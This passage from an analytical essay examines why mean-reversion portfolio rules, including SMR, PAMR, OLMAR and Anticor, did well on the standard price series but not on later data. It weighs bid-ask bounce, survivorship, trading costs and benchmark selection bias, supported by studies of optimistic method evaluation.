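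Coarse price steps make the problem worse for low-priced stocks. Until 1997 the New York Stock Exchange quoted most stocks in eighths of a dollar, so the spread on a $4 stock was normally at least 3%. With bid and ask at $4.00 and $4.125, the same calculation gives 2.8 billion, which is close to what Moon and colleagues found for Kin Ark. Bounce can therefore produce profits of this size with no real price reversal. This doesn't prove that Kin Ark's gains came from bounce, since its real value also moved a great deal and its price may have been well above $4.

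Rounding has a similar effect even without a spread. If a stock's value moves from $4.05 to $4.07 and back, its price rounded to the nearest eighth of a dollar moves from $4.00 to $4.125 and back. A 0.5% rise and fall in value then appears as a 3% rise and fall in price.

SMR is especially exposed to these errors because it picks the day's worst performer, which tends to favour stocks that happened to close at the bid and stocks with wide spreads relative to their price. Most studies deduct a small percentage for trading costs, but this corrects little of the error when the spread is 3%.

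Since the series consist of closing prices, those made up of individual stocks almost certainly contain some bounce, though its size is unknown. Borodin and colleagues argued that spreads are usually small for stocks with a large market value, which they said made up all their series except TSE. That argument is reasonable for SP500 and DJIA, where little of the forecast gain materialised anyway, but less convincing for a stock as volatile as Kin Ark.

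The published files don't settle the matter, because they contain neither bids and asks nor the prices themselves. *Datasets and Suplementary Material for a Portfolio Selection Paper*, by Borodin, El-Yaniv and Gogan, describes each file as a table of price relatives with one row per day and one column per stock. Researchers could run a partial test by choosing the stock at one day's close and buying it at the next day's close. In Roll's model, bounce creates correlation only between consecutive price changes, so this delay should remove any profit due to bounce from a rule that uses only the last day's return. Losing the profit would not prove that bounce had produced it, because a real price reversal may also be over within a day.

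### Stocks that survived

Survivorship bias arises when researchers build a historical dataset only from companies that survived to the end of the period. The stocks that Borodin and colleagues collected all traded every day, and none went bankrupt or became almost worthless. They chose the SP500 stocks by market value in April 2003, more than two months after the series ends. NYSE(N) is even more selective, because its stocks had to survive both the 22 years of NYSE(O) and the 25 that followed.

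This kind of selection should help rules that buy losers more than it helps buy-and-hold. A company whose price has fallen steeply may recover or fail, and the selection removes those that fail. SMR would also keep buying a failing company as long as it was the day's worst performer.

Toikka (2018) tested the effect of survivorship on the Helsinki exchange in a bachelor's thesis, *Performance of the Passive Aggressive Mean Reversion trading algorithm*. He ran PAMR from March 2008 to March 2018 on two sets of companies: the members of the main Helsinki index in 2008, which an investor could have known at the start, and its members in 2018. PAMR did better on the 2018 set, which confirms that survivorship inflates the results. But buy-and-hold would probably also have gained from knowing which companies would still be in the index ten years later, so the difference between the two sets doesn't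 measure how much survivorship favours PAMR in particular.

Survivorship alone is unlikely to explain the results on NYSE(O). SMR's wealth would have to halve 48 times to fall to the level of buy-and-hold. A few failing companies would not do that much damage unless one of them lost nearly all its value in a single day while SMR held it. The SP500 stocks were also clearly selected after the fact, yet only 7% of the forecast gain materialised there. Xie and colleagues describe the three later series as complete panels too, so they leave out any stock that disappeared midway, yet they show no price reversal worth trading.

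Borodin and colleagues also ran NYSE(O) backwards, so that all 36 stocks fell over the 22 years. Buy-and-hold then reduced wealth to 0.11 times its starting value, while the stronger version of Anticor still multiplied it by 1,384. More than half of Anticor's daily lead over buy-and-hold survived, so most of that lead can't come from every stock in the original series having eventually risen. The experiment can't show whether bid-ask bounce contributes to the lead, because bounce looks the same in both directions.

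### Stronger reversals in earlier decades

Short-term price reversals may also have been stronger in the past. The two New York series are the best evidence in the table, because the 23 stocks in NYSE(N) are also in NYSE(O). The share of the forecast gain that materialised fell from 0.30 in 1962–1984 to 0.14 in 1985–2010, and the actual daily lead fell from 0.74% to 0.31%. The three series that end after 2010 show nothing useful.

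We would expect such a decline if traders found the pattern and competed it away. Borodin and colleagues warned that the market would quickly react to any method that beat it consistently and by a wide margin. But the table can't separate the effect of time from that of the type of stock. The recent American series contain only Dow Jones companies, which are among the largest and most heavily traded in the world, and the table has no comparable series from before 2001. Price steps also shrank, to sixteenths of a dollar in 1997 and to cents in 2001, so bid-ask bounce should have declined over the same period, whether or not real price reversals did. It is therefore plausible that prices tended to reverse more strongly in earlier decades, but these series don't establish it.

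MSCI doesn't fit either explanation well. It covers 2006 to 2010, yet 26% of the forecast gain materialised, almost as much as on NYSE(O). Bid-ask bounce is very unlikely to be the reason, because each asset is an index of many stocks whose bounces largely cancel out.

Differences in closing times are a more likely cause. The Tokyo exchange closes 14 or 15 hours before New York, so good news during the American trading day lifts the New York index at once and the Japanese index only the next day. This kind of delay makes buying laggards look profitable. The pattern would be real, but investors could not earn the profit at the recorded prices. By the time they know the New York close and can rank the indices, it is many hours too late to buy Japanese stocks at that day's closing price.

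## Results on other price series, with and without trading costs

Moon and colleagues also ran the mean-reversion rules on newer price data. They ran every test twice, once without trading costs and once with a 0.25% charge on each purchase and each sale. Comparing the four sets of results helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of the costs.

### Ten groups of large American stocks

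The newer data come from the 505 stocks in the S&P 500 index on 31 October 2018. Moon and colleagues removed 111 stocks that were not yet listed at the start of 2000 and five with faulty data. They sorted the other 389 alphabetically by ticker symbol and divided them into ten groups of 38 or 39 stocks, each with 4,527 days of prices from 2000 to 2017. Alphabetical order is unrelated to how prices move, so the groups are close to random samples of the 389 stocks.

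The tests included two versions of TCO, the rule that penalises trading. TCO-1 predicts that each stock will reverse its last daily move, as PAMR does, and TCO-2 predicts a return to the five-day average, as OLMAR does. The table shows the number of series on which each rule ended with more wealth than buy-and-hold.

| Rule | Standard series, no costs | Standard series, 0.25% | Later groups, no costs | Later groups, 0.25% |
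|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMR | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| SMAR | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PAMR | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OLMAR | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TCO-1 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TCO-2 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Without costs, the rules still beat buy-and-hold on most of the later groups, but by far less than on NYSE(N), where OLMAR finished with 14 million times as much as buy-and-hold. On average over the ten groups (geometric mean), buy-and-hold multiplied wealth by 8.5, OLMAR by 18, PAMR by 38 and TCO-1, the best of the six, by 47. SMR multiplied it by 10, the same as simple daily rebalancing to equal shares.

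Before trading costs, OLMAR's daily log growth exceeded that of buy-and-hold by 0.12 to 0.63 percentage points on the standard series. On the later groups, its lead averaged only 0.02 points and reached 0.11 in the best group.

The results also varied enormously between groups. OLMAR turned 1 into 0.11 on one group and into 840 on another, although the groups differ only in the spelling of their ticker symbols. Because of this variation, OLMAR's average lead is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. PAMR's average lead is about two and a half times its standard error, so PAMR probably kept a small advantage before costs.

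Overfitted parameters might explain part of the shrinkage. *Adaptive Robust Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) warns that researchers usually tune the parameters of these rules on the benchmark series, and that these defaults may not suit other data. But this can't be the main cause, because SMR has no parameters to tune and its daily lead over buy-and-hold still fell from 0.16 points on NYSE(N) to less than 0.01 on the later groups.

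### How costs reverse a small lead

With a charge of 0.25% per trade, SMR, SMAR, PAMR and OLMAR each lost more than 99% of the starting money on all ten later groups. The same charge also ruined OLMAR on four of the six standard series. On those six series, the size of its lead determined the outcome.

| Series | OLMAR's daily lead before costs | Daily loss to costs | Daily lead after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
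| NYSE(O) | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| TSE | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| MSCI | 0.28 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| NYSE(N) | 0.26 | 0.35 | −0.09 |
| DJIA | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| SP500 | 0.12 | 0.35 | −0.23 |

All figures are percentage points of daily log growth. Trading costs reduced growth by almost the same amount on every series, because OLMAR moves roughly 70% of its money every day regardless of how accurate its forecasts are. It therefore has to beat buy-and-hold by about 0.36 points a day before costs to match it after costs. Its lead was that large only on NYSE(O) and TSE, and it fell well short on all the later groups.

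TCO-2 traded much less when trading was expensive. With costs, it beat buy-and-hold on all six standard series, so a researcher who used only those series could reasonably have concluded that it had solved the cost problem. On the ten later groups, it beat buy-and-hold seven times without costs but only twice with them, and with costs it lost money four times. It took both the new data and the costs to make TCO-2 trail buy-and-hold in most cases.

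The charge of 0.25% may be too high for the later years. Moon and colleagues based it on a 1998 study by Donald Keim and Ananth Madhavan, who put the lowest total cost of institutional trades on the New York and American exchanges at 0.26% for sales and 0.31% for purchases. Large stocks have become cheaper to trade since then. But for much of NYSE(O), 0.25% is probably far too low. Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong (2014), in *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity*, note that trading costs fell steeply after brokers' commissions were deregulated in the mid-1970s, and more than half of that series predates the change. Using a single rate for all periods therefore overstates the rules' returns after costs on old data.

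Lower costs would not have helped much on the later groups. If OLMAR and PAMR trade as heavily there as on the standard series, a charge of about 0.012% per trade would cancel OLMAR's average lead, and about 0.02% would cancel PAMR's. Few investors who trade most of their portfolio at the close every day could keep their total costs that low, because those costs include the effect of their own orders on the price.

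### Three later series at a lower cost

Xie and colleagues tested similar rules at a cost of 0.1%, which covers both the sale of one stock and the purchase of another. Moon and colleagues charge 0.25% for the sale and another 0.25% for the purchase, so the same switch costs 0.5% in their study.

Even at the lower cost, PAMR lost about nine tenths of its money on all three later series, while buy-and-hold made a profit on each.

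| Series | Buy-and-hold | PAMR | OLMAR | TCO-2 | Anticor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai stocks, 2014–2018 | 2.04 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 1.91 |
| Dow Jones stocks, 2019–2023 | 1.42 | 0.081 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| Dow Jones stocks, 2008–2016 | 2.19 | 0.101 | 0.89 | 2.50 | 2.67 |

PAMR would have trailed even without trading costs. It ignores costs when it chooses a portfolio, so it would have made the same trades without them, and it can't have paid more than about 0.1% of its wealth a day. Adding back that maximum every day would raise its final wealth only to about 0.34, 0.27 and 0.84. On these series, changing the data was enough to reverse the ranking, as we would expect, since recent losers did not usefully outperform the average stock there. Costs could, however, explain OLMAR's result on the Dow Jones stocks of 2008–2016. If it moved 70% of its money a day, it would have ended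 with about 4 without costs, well ahead of buy-and-hold.

Anticor came much closer to matching buy-and-hold than PAMR did, and beat buy-and-hold on one series. This is probably because Anticor moves money only where recent prices show the correlations it trades on, and because it spreads its money over 29 window lengths.

The ranking of the rules also changed. Xie and colleagues included the online Newton step, an algorithm that shifts money towards the fixed splits that would have done best so far. On NYSE(O), it multiplied wealth by 94, while PAMR multiplied it by 44 trillion. PAMR also did better on NYSE(N), TSE and MSCI. The online Newton step beat PAMR on the other two standard series and on all three later ones. On the Dow Jones stocks of 2008–2016, it finished with 4.76 times its starting wealth and PAMR with 0.101 times. A researcher who chose between the two by their results on the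 New York series would have picked the worse performer for every later series in the study.

Two other replications use prices from 2018 or later, but they add little evidence. In *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2024), OLMAR gained 8.4% over 2018 and 2019 while equal buy-and-hold gained 18.1%. A rule that holds only a few stocks can easily fall that far behind by chance in two years. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework For Financial Portfolio Management* (2024) reports that rules that buy recent losers did worst on a set of stocks, but the test ran only from 14 October to 11 December 2019.

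### Companies chosen in hindsight

The ten groups contain only companies that were in the S&P 500 in 2018, which makes buy-and-hold look better than it would have been for an investor in 2000. Buying and holding equal amounts of the stocks in each group multiplied wealth by 8.5 on average. The index rose by only about 80% over those years, although part of the difference is because the index leaves out dividends and gives large companies more weight.

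On one of the ten groups, buy-and-hold multiplied wealth by 24 and daily rebalancing to equal shares by only 11. Buy-and-hold can come out ahead like this when a few stocks rise enormously, because the holder never sells them. *Adaptive Robust Online Portfolio Selection* includes a Hong Kong series of 30 index members chosen for their high market value. One of them rose more than a hundredfold between 2012 and 2021, so an investor who put a thirtieth of their money into it and held on would have more than tripled their total wealth from that stock alone. A company that grew that much was probably not among the largest in 2012.

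To see how much this matters, suppose buy-and-hold had earned half as much on each of the ten groups. With costs of 0.25%, TCO-2 would then have beaten it on four groups instead of two, and the other five rules would still have beaten it on none. SMR, SMAR, PAMR and OLMAR lost nearly all their money, so they would have done badly whatever buy-and-hold had earned. The selection also helps the rules, because it removes failing companies.

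### An unfair sample or a changed market

Moon and colleagues conclude that NYSE(O) and NYSE(N) are unrepresentative and biased towards mean reversion, and offer their ten groups as alternative benchmarks. But these groups cover a different period as well as different stocks. So NYSE(O) may have been a fair sample of a market in which prices tended to reverse, and the market may have changed later.

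Finance researchers have measured short-term reversals across the whole American stock market. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a strategy that each day buys the stocks that trailed the average the day before and shorts those that beat it, with positions proportional to the gap. They applied it to American common stocks priced above $5, and separately to ten groups of stocks sorted by market value. The table gives average daily returns before costs.

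| Year | All stocks | Smallest tenth | Largest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | 3.57% | 0.04% |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.58% | 0.03% |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 0.57% | −0.04% |

Over all stocks, the return fell by about 90% in twelve years, which supports the view that the market changed. But the choice of stocks mattered at least as much. Even in 1995, the strategy earned a great deal on small companies but almost nothing on the largest ones. PAMR's failure on recent Dow Jones stocks is therefore weak evidence of a change over time. The figures begin in 1995, so they don't show whether large stocks reversed more strongly in the years of NYSE(O).

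Part of the decline may only reflect weaker bid-ask bounce, because price steps shrank. In 1995 the average stock in the smallest tenth cost about $11, so a price step of an eighth of a dollar was 1.1% of its price. By 2007 the step was one cent, or less than 0.1%.

Monthly returns also show a decline, and they are less vulnerable to this problem because a bounce of one price step is small compared with a typical month's move. Chordia and colleagues found that the influence of last month's return on this month's fell by 43% after American exchanges began quoting prices in cents in January 2001. In *Short-Term Reversals and the Efficiency of Liquidity Provision* (2014), Cheng, Hameed and colleagues report that buying the previous month's losers and betting against its winners earned no significant profit after 2000, except among the smallest companies. *Evolution of short-term contrarian profits*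 (2023) also reports that such profits have largely vanished since 2000.

The standard series show signs of the same decline. *Meta-Learning the Optimal Mixture of Strategies for Online Portfolio Selection* (2025) tests the older rules on only the last quarter of each series. PAMR multiplied wealth by 62 on the last quarter of NYSE(O) (roughly 1979 to 1984) but by only 1.59 on the last quarter of NYSE(N) (roughly 2004 to 2010), even though the second period is about 200 days longer.

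Cheng and colleagues suggest why reversals would weaken. When an investor has to sell in a hurry, cautious traders will buy only at a discount. The price drops, and its later recovery rewards them for carrying the risk. As more traders compete for these trades, each carries less of the risk and the discount shrinks. In their model, reversals disappear as the number of such traders grows without limit. Electronic trading and smaller price steps made it much cheaper to enter this business.

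Events in August 2007 suggest how crowded mean-reversion trading had become. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy lost 6.85% in three days and regained most of it on the fourth, while other markets were fairly calm for the first two days. They infer that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, and that many others held similar positions.

Publishing a profitable pattern could also have drawn traders to it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 characteristics that published studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the years covered by the original studies, the characteristics' returns were 26% lower between the end of each study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

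The middle period separates the two explanations because few traders know of an unpublished finding, so a decline at that stage mainly reflects luck and selection in the original study. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on this bias, because some traders may have heard of the result early. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. When they allowed for whatever affected all the predictors in the same month, returns after publication were still 53% lower than in the original studies, so a general decline in such profits over time doesn't fully explain the result.

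These percentages don't carry over directly to online portfolio selection, because most of the 97 predictors work over months and across the whole market. But they do suggest that the ordinary effects of selection and publication are too small to explain why OLMAR's average daily lead was 97% lower on the later groups than on NYSE(O). Daily reversals seem to have weakened far more than the typical predictor, and publication may not have been the main reason. Chordia and colleagues found that monthly reversals were still statistically significant after a well-known 1990 article described them, but not after January 2001. That timing suggests that cheaper trading weakened them, although the shorter period after 2001 also makes significance harder to reach.

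Both explanations therefore have support. Reversals weakened across the market, and even when they were strong, profits depended heavily on the choice of stocks. Researchers could compare the two explanations directly by running the rules on many random groups of New York stocks from 1962 to 1984, including companies that later failed. If most groups gave results like those on NYSE(O), the series was typical of its time and the market has changed since, but if NYSE(O) stood out, its stocks were an unusual selection.

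In either case, the old series is an unfair sample for an investor deciding how to trade now, because the claim is about future prices. Khandani and Lo had also documented much of the decline in 2007, before the best-known of these rules, PAMR and OLMAR, appeared in 2012.

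## How a field's shared datasets come to suit its methods

Portfolio researchers kept using the old series after 2007 because they needed to compare each new rule with earlier ones, which had been tested on those series. This habit can gradually make a field's datasets suit its methods, even if every researcher is honest.

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, described how this happens with heuristic algorithms, which search for good solutions to hard problems without guaranteeing the best one. Test problems usually first appear in a paper that introduces a new algorithm, and that paper would probably not exist if the algorithm had done badly on them. Problems that existing algorithms solve well are therefore more likely to become standard. An algorithm with different strengths then does poorly on the standard problems, and its inventor is less likely to publish it. Hooker stressed that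 he was not criticising anyone's integrity. He argued from experience and gave no counts, but the history of the standard price series fits his argument well.

### How the standard series accumulated

Cover used NYSE(O) to illustrate an algorithm whose guarantee holds for every price series, so the choice of stocks mattered little for that purpose. Later researchers used the same prices to rank rules without such a guarantee, which made the choice of stocks much more important.

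NYSE(O) then became a test that some kinds of rule could hardly pass. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the online Newton step, which favours assets that have done well so far, did far worse than OLMAR on NYSE(O) but much better on all three later series. Someone who invented the online Newton step today and tried it first on NYSE(O) might well give up on it.

Researchers can also repair a rule that fails, as PAMR's designers did when they developed OLMAR in response to PAMR's loss on DJIA. In their survey, Li and Hoi identify the same weakness in a second rule, confidence-weighted mean reversion, which also relies on a single day's price moves. Such repairs are normal in research and may produce better methods, but researchers make them only in response to failures on markets in the collection.

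Two papers introduced the other five standard series to the field, and each paper also proposed a trading rule. The table shows how each rule performed on the series from its own paper, using Xie and colleagues' results at a trading cost of 0.1%.

| Series | Rule introduced in the same paper | Final wealth with that rule | Final wealth with buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSE | Anticor | 33.5 | 1.61 |
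| SP500 | Anticor | 4.41 | 1.34 |
| DJIA | Anticor | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| NYSE(N) | PAMR | 5,689 | 18.06 |
| MSCI | PAMR | 6.05 | 0.91 |

The new rule beat buy-and-hold every time. That would also happen if the rules were simply good, so the table alone doesn't show that the collection is biased. But on the three later series, which neither paper could have included, Anticor beat buy-and-hold once and PAMR never did.

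An invented example shows how much this process can distort a comparison without any misconduct. Suppose half of all price series suit rules that buy losers and the other half suit rules that buy winners. Each kind of rule beats the previous best method on 90% of the series that suit it and 30% of the others, or 60% overall. The first researchers all try loser-buying rules, each on one randomly chosen series, and publish only if the rule wins. Three quarters of the series in their papers will suit loser-buying rules. If later researchers test on those series, a new loser-buying rule will win 75% of the time and a new winner-buying rule only 45%, although the two kinds are equally good over all series.

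Real fields are less strict than this. PAMR's designers published its loss on the DJIA dataset, and Xie and colleagues included five datasets on which their own rule ranked in the middle.

### Four of the six standard series

Datasets can also drop out of use. The paper that introduced AOLNPM, the rule Xie and colleagues set out to improve, tested it on NYSE(O), NYSE(N), TSE and MSCI but left out SP500 and DJIA. The four it used have the strongest price reversals of the standard series by Xie and colleagues' measure, and AOLNPM relies on price reversals.

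In the published results, AOLNPM beat every other rule in the comparison on all four series. Xie and colleagues reran it on all six series, alongside eleven other strategies that use only past prices. It came first on MSCI, second on NYSE(O) and TSE, and third on NYSE(N), but only seventh on DJIA and eighth on SP500. It still beat buy-and-hold on DJIA and SP500, the two series omitted from the published results, but including them would have made it hard to present AOLNPM as the best available rule.

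A small part of this difference may come from tuning. AOLNPM's designers set its step size separately for each series, and the value for MSCI is 60 times the value for NYSE(N). Xie and colleagues had no such values for DJIA and SP500, so they used the one for TSE.

None of this shows that anyone chose the four series for their results. There are 15 ways to pick four series out of six, so a random choice would select the four most favourable about 7% of the time. Xie and colleagues did not publish their measurements until November 2026, after AOLNPM had appeared. There could be ordinary reasons for leaving out the other two series, such as DJIA's short length and its overlap with SP500, although the omission affects readers in the same way whatever the reason.

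### Concentration on a few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how heavily machine learning researchers rely on a few datasets. They analysed 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of research papers and datasets, and sorted them into 133 tasks. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. It would be 0.60, for example, if a fifth of the datasets accounted for four fifths of all uses.

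The median task's Gini coefficient for dataset use reached 0.60 in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker in language processing. Over half of all dataset uses involved datasets from twelve institutions.

A lack of new datasets doesn't explain this. In the median task, researchers had created 62.5% of the datasets for that task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of uses. Only about 7% of image-generation papers used a dataset designed for image generation.

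Concentration alone doesn't prove bias, since a single dataset could in principle be representative. Koch and colleagues also give good reasons for concentration. Researchers need to study a benchmark closely before they can trust it, and large datasets are expensive to make. But when a field relies on only a few datasets, those that happen to suit a method are less likely to be balanced by others that don't. In optimisation research, Falkenauer (1998) concluded that concentrating on one set of benchmark problems can easily lead to publications of limited use for solving practical problems.

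### New methods in their own papers and in later ones

If this kind of selection is common, new methods should do better in the papers that introduce them than in later comparisons. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues tested this in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (2021), using methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. They looked for pairs of methods compared both in the paper that introduced the newer one and in a later paper by people who had developed neither.

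Buchka and colleagues found 19 such pairs. The newer method won in 18 of the 19 introductory papers, or 95%, but in only 64% of the 77 later comparisons. When they counted the separate tests within each paper, the figures were 83% and 61%. Both sets of figures cover the same pairs of methods, so general progress in the field can't explain the gap. The newer methods still won most of the later comparisons, which suggests the field did make some progress.

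The gap has several possible causes besides the choice of datasets. If a paper is published only when its method wins, almost every introductory paper will report a win, and some of those wins will be due to luck. Buchka and colleagues also point out that researchers tend to look for a programming error when their own method does badly, but may accept a bad result for a competitor. The survey was small and informal, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were introductory.

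*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* looks more directly at the choice of datasets. Feature selection means choosing which measurements in a dataset a model should use. The review covers 28 studies from 1994 to 2025, nearly all of which introduced a new method. Only four of them used nci9, a difficult dataset with nine classes of cancer. Two older papers reported error rates on it, and a third reported only running times. The fourth, from 2024, reported an accuracy of 58.3% for its new method, slightly below an existing method's 60%. The new method's average accuracy over eight datasets, including nci9, was 84.0%. Without nci9 it would have been 87.6%.

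However, if nci9 is equally hard for every method, leaving it out raises all the averages and doesn't change the ranking. Leaving it out helps a new method only if that method does badly on nci9 relative to the others, as happened by a small margin in the 2024 paper.

The review also found that new methods won less often in studies with more datasets. Up to 2010, the studies used 3.4 datasets on average, and their new methods beat all competitors on every one. In the 2020s, the average was 11 datasets, and the new methods won on 68.5% of them. We would expect this if researchers can find a few favourable datasets more easily than many. But the average number of competitors also rose from 2.6 to 7.7, and a method wins less often when it has to beat more competitors. Improving on existing methods also gets harder as a field matures.

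### Testing methods on each other's datasets

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, separated the effect of the datasets from other causes. They took two methods for the same task, each from the paper that introduced it, and tested each one with the other paper's study design (its datasets, competing methods and scoring criteria). The main advantage of this approach, which they call cross-design validation, is that the experimenters don't choose the new test conditions themselves.

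Nießl and colleagues did this for two tasks in biology. The first is to divide patients with the same type of cancer into groups, ideally ones that differ in survival. PINSPlus and NEMO are methods for this task, and their designers tested them mainly on real patient data. The second is to find genes whose activity differs between two sets of samples. For this task, they compared SFMEB and MBCdeg, whose designers relied mainly on simulated data.

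| Method | Result with its own paper's design | Result with the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly ahead of all three competitors | Fourth at best among eight methods |
| NEMO | Best overall, by a modest margin | Still ahead of its competitors |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 simulated settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good, apart from failures in some settings | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

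Three of the four methods did worse. Nießl and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time and found that the datasets had the largest effect. PINSPlus always came first on survival when they used the datasets from its own paper, regardless of the competitors and the exact scoring rule, but it was among the worst when they used the NEMO paper's datasets.

The PINSPlus result is surprising because both teams took their data from the same public cancer archive. The PINSPlus paper covers 34 types of cancer, including all ten in the NEMO paper. PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival in nine of those ten when it used the data from its own paper. The two teams prepared the data differently, and Nießl and colleagues think this accounts for most of the difference in results. Researchers can therefore favour a method by how they process the data as well as by which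 data they choose.

They discuss four explanations for such declines. Researchers may choose a study design that suits their method, or keep adjusting the method until it suits the design. They can do either in good faith, because people who have to make many debatable choices tend to find the convenient ones reasonable.

The other two explanations are innocent. The first is user expertise, because the inventors of a method know how to set it up for new data, while other users may rely on unsuitable settings. Nießl and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their own results, since the designers of PINSPlus might have rescaled the NEMO paper's data before running the method on it. The second is the intended field of use, because a method that does worse outside its field may still be the right choice within it. SFMEB, for example, avoids a correction step that can go wrong when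 samples differ greatly, but it had little chance to benefit from this in the MBCdeg paper's simulations.

Expertise explains little in the portfolio case. SMR just buys the previous day's worst performer, so even an inexperienced user can hardly set it up wrongly. Intended use is more relevant, because SMR relies on price reversals and is meant for markets where they occur. That is a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't help an investor who can't tell in advance whether prices will reverse.

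With only four methods, the experiment can't show how common such declines are. Nießl and colleagues found no sign of manipulation. A software error in the SFMEB paper had inflated the scores of some of SFMEB's competitors, so its real lead was larger than its designers reported. NEMO, the method that held up, was also the one whose designers had taken most of their study design from their own earlier published comparison, which left them less room to fit the tests to the new method.

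### What sharing datasets can prevent

Nießl and colleagues recommend that authors also test a new method with a study design from someone else's paper. A shared benchmark makes this normal practice for a whole field. Kerschke, Auger and colleagues, reporting on a seminar about benchmarking in optimisation, write that authors frequently cherry-pick test problems and settings such as how long the algorithms may run. Researchers who must report results on the same six price series as everyone else have much less room to do this, although the AOLNPM example shows that they still have some if they can leave series out.

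Shared data have other advantages. Koch and colleagues note that researchers without much money can use datasets that richer institutions have paid for. Sharing also makes errors easier to find. Xie and colleagues checked their versions of the older rules against published results on the same series. Most agreed closely, but their version of AOLNPM finished with about half the published wealth on TSE, and they could not find out why. If they had used different data, nobody would have noticed the discrepancy. Shared benchmarks can also guide a field well for a long time. According to the article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ImageNet reliably supported better image models for nearly a decade despite intense competition.

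But sharing can't remove a bias that the datasets have in common. If researchers compare methods A and B on a set of datasets, the average difference between their scores is

q(A) − q(B) + average of [f(A, d) − f(B, d)] + noise

where q is general quality and f is dataset-method fit, as before. If each team picks its own datasets, the middle term varies from paper to paper. Teams that favour their own methods will then tend to contradict one another, which warns readers that something is wrong. If all teams use the same datasets, the middle term is the same in every paper. Fifty papers can then agree that A is better and all be wrong for the same reason. Additional papers may reduce the noise, but they leave this error untouched.

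Close agreement between Xie and colleagues' results and the earlier ones therefore shows that both teams programmed the rules in much the same way, but not how the rules would perform on other prices. Testing that requires data from outside the shared collection, which is difficult to choose fairly in many fields. Hooker doubted that researchers would recognise a representative set of test problems, because hardly anyone has access to the full range of problems that arise in practice.

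## How far the choice of datasets alone can move a ranking

We can estimate how much an unrepresentative choice of datasets could distort a comparison, even if nobody can tell whether a field's datasets are representative. A simple model gives the order of magnitude, and several teams have measured the effect by ranking the same methods on many selections of datasets.

### What picking the best datasets adds

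Take two methods, A and B, and write A's lead over B on dataset i as

gapᵢ = d + t × zᵢ

Here d is the general gap, A's average lead across all the datasets the claim covers (in the earlier formulas, d stood for a dataset). If d is negative, A is the worse method. The zᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so t measures how much the lead varies between datasets. This variation comes mostly from dataset-method fit and partly from noise.

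If A's inventors test both methods on n datasets and report only the k on which A does best relative to B, the reported lead is d plus t times the average of the k largest zᵢ. With 13 datasets, the four largest zᵢ are on average 1.67, 1.16, 0.85 and 0.60. Their mean is 1.07, so reporting only the best four datasets adds about 1.07t to A's lead.

If A is really worse by 0.5t, it will appear better by about 0.57t on the four of 13 datasets that favour it most. On fresh datasets it will again be worse by 0.5t. Picking the best four would put A ahead in more than nine out of ten collections of 13. A would come out ahead only 16% of the time if the inventors picked four datasets at random, and about 4% of the time if they reported all 13.

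| Datasets reported | Datasets tested | Added to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.67t |
| 4 | 13 | 1.07t |
| 6 | 13 | 0.81t |
| 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 20 | 85 | 1.29t |
| 4 | 100 | 2.10t |

The share of the available datasets that a paper reports matters more than the number. Picking the best 20 of 85 datasets distorts a comparison more than picking the best four of 13, even though a paper with results on 20 datasets looks more thorough. Readers usually see how many datasets a paper reports but rarely learn how many it could have used.

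### When a lead shrinks and when it reverses

The same selection can cause shrinkage or a ranking reversal, depending on the ratio of d to t. The next table again assumes that A's inventors report the best four of 13 datasets.

| General gap | Reported lead | Lead on fresh datasets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2t | 3.07t | 2t | Lead shrinks by about a third |
| 0.5t | 1.57t | 0.5t | Lead shrinks by about two thirds |
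| −0.5t | 0.57t | −0.5t | Ranking reversal |
| −1.5t | −0.43t | −1.5t | A trails on both |

If the choice of datasets favours a method that is really better than its rival, removing that advantage can only shrink the method's lead, apart from chance. The ranking can reverse only if the favoured method is worse, but by less than the choice of datasets adds to its results. If it is much worse, even its four best datasets are usually not enough to put it ahead.

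Real values of t can be large. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) describes a standard deviation of seven percentage points in the difference between two methods' error rates as common when classifying patients from the activity of thousands of genes. If t is seven points, choosing the four of 13 datasets that most favour a method adds about 7.5 points to its lead, so a method that is 3.5 points worse would look four points better.

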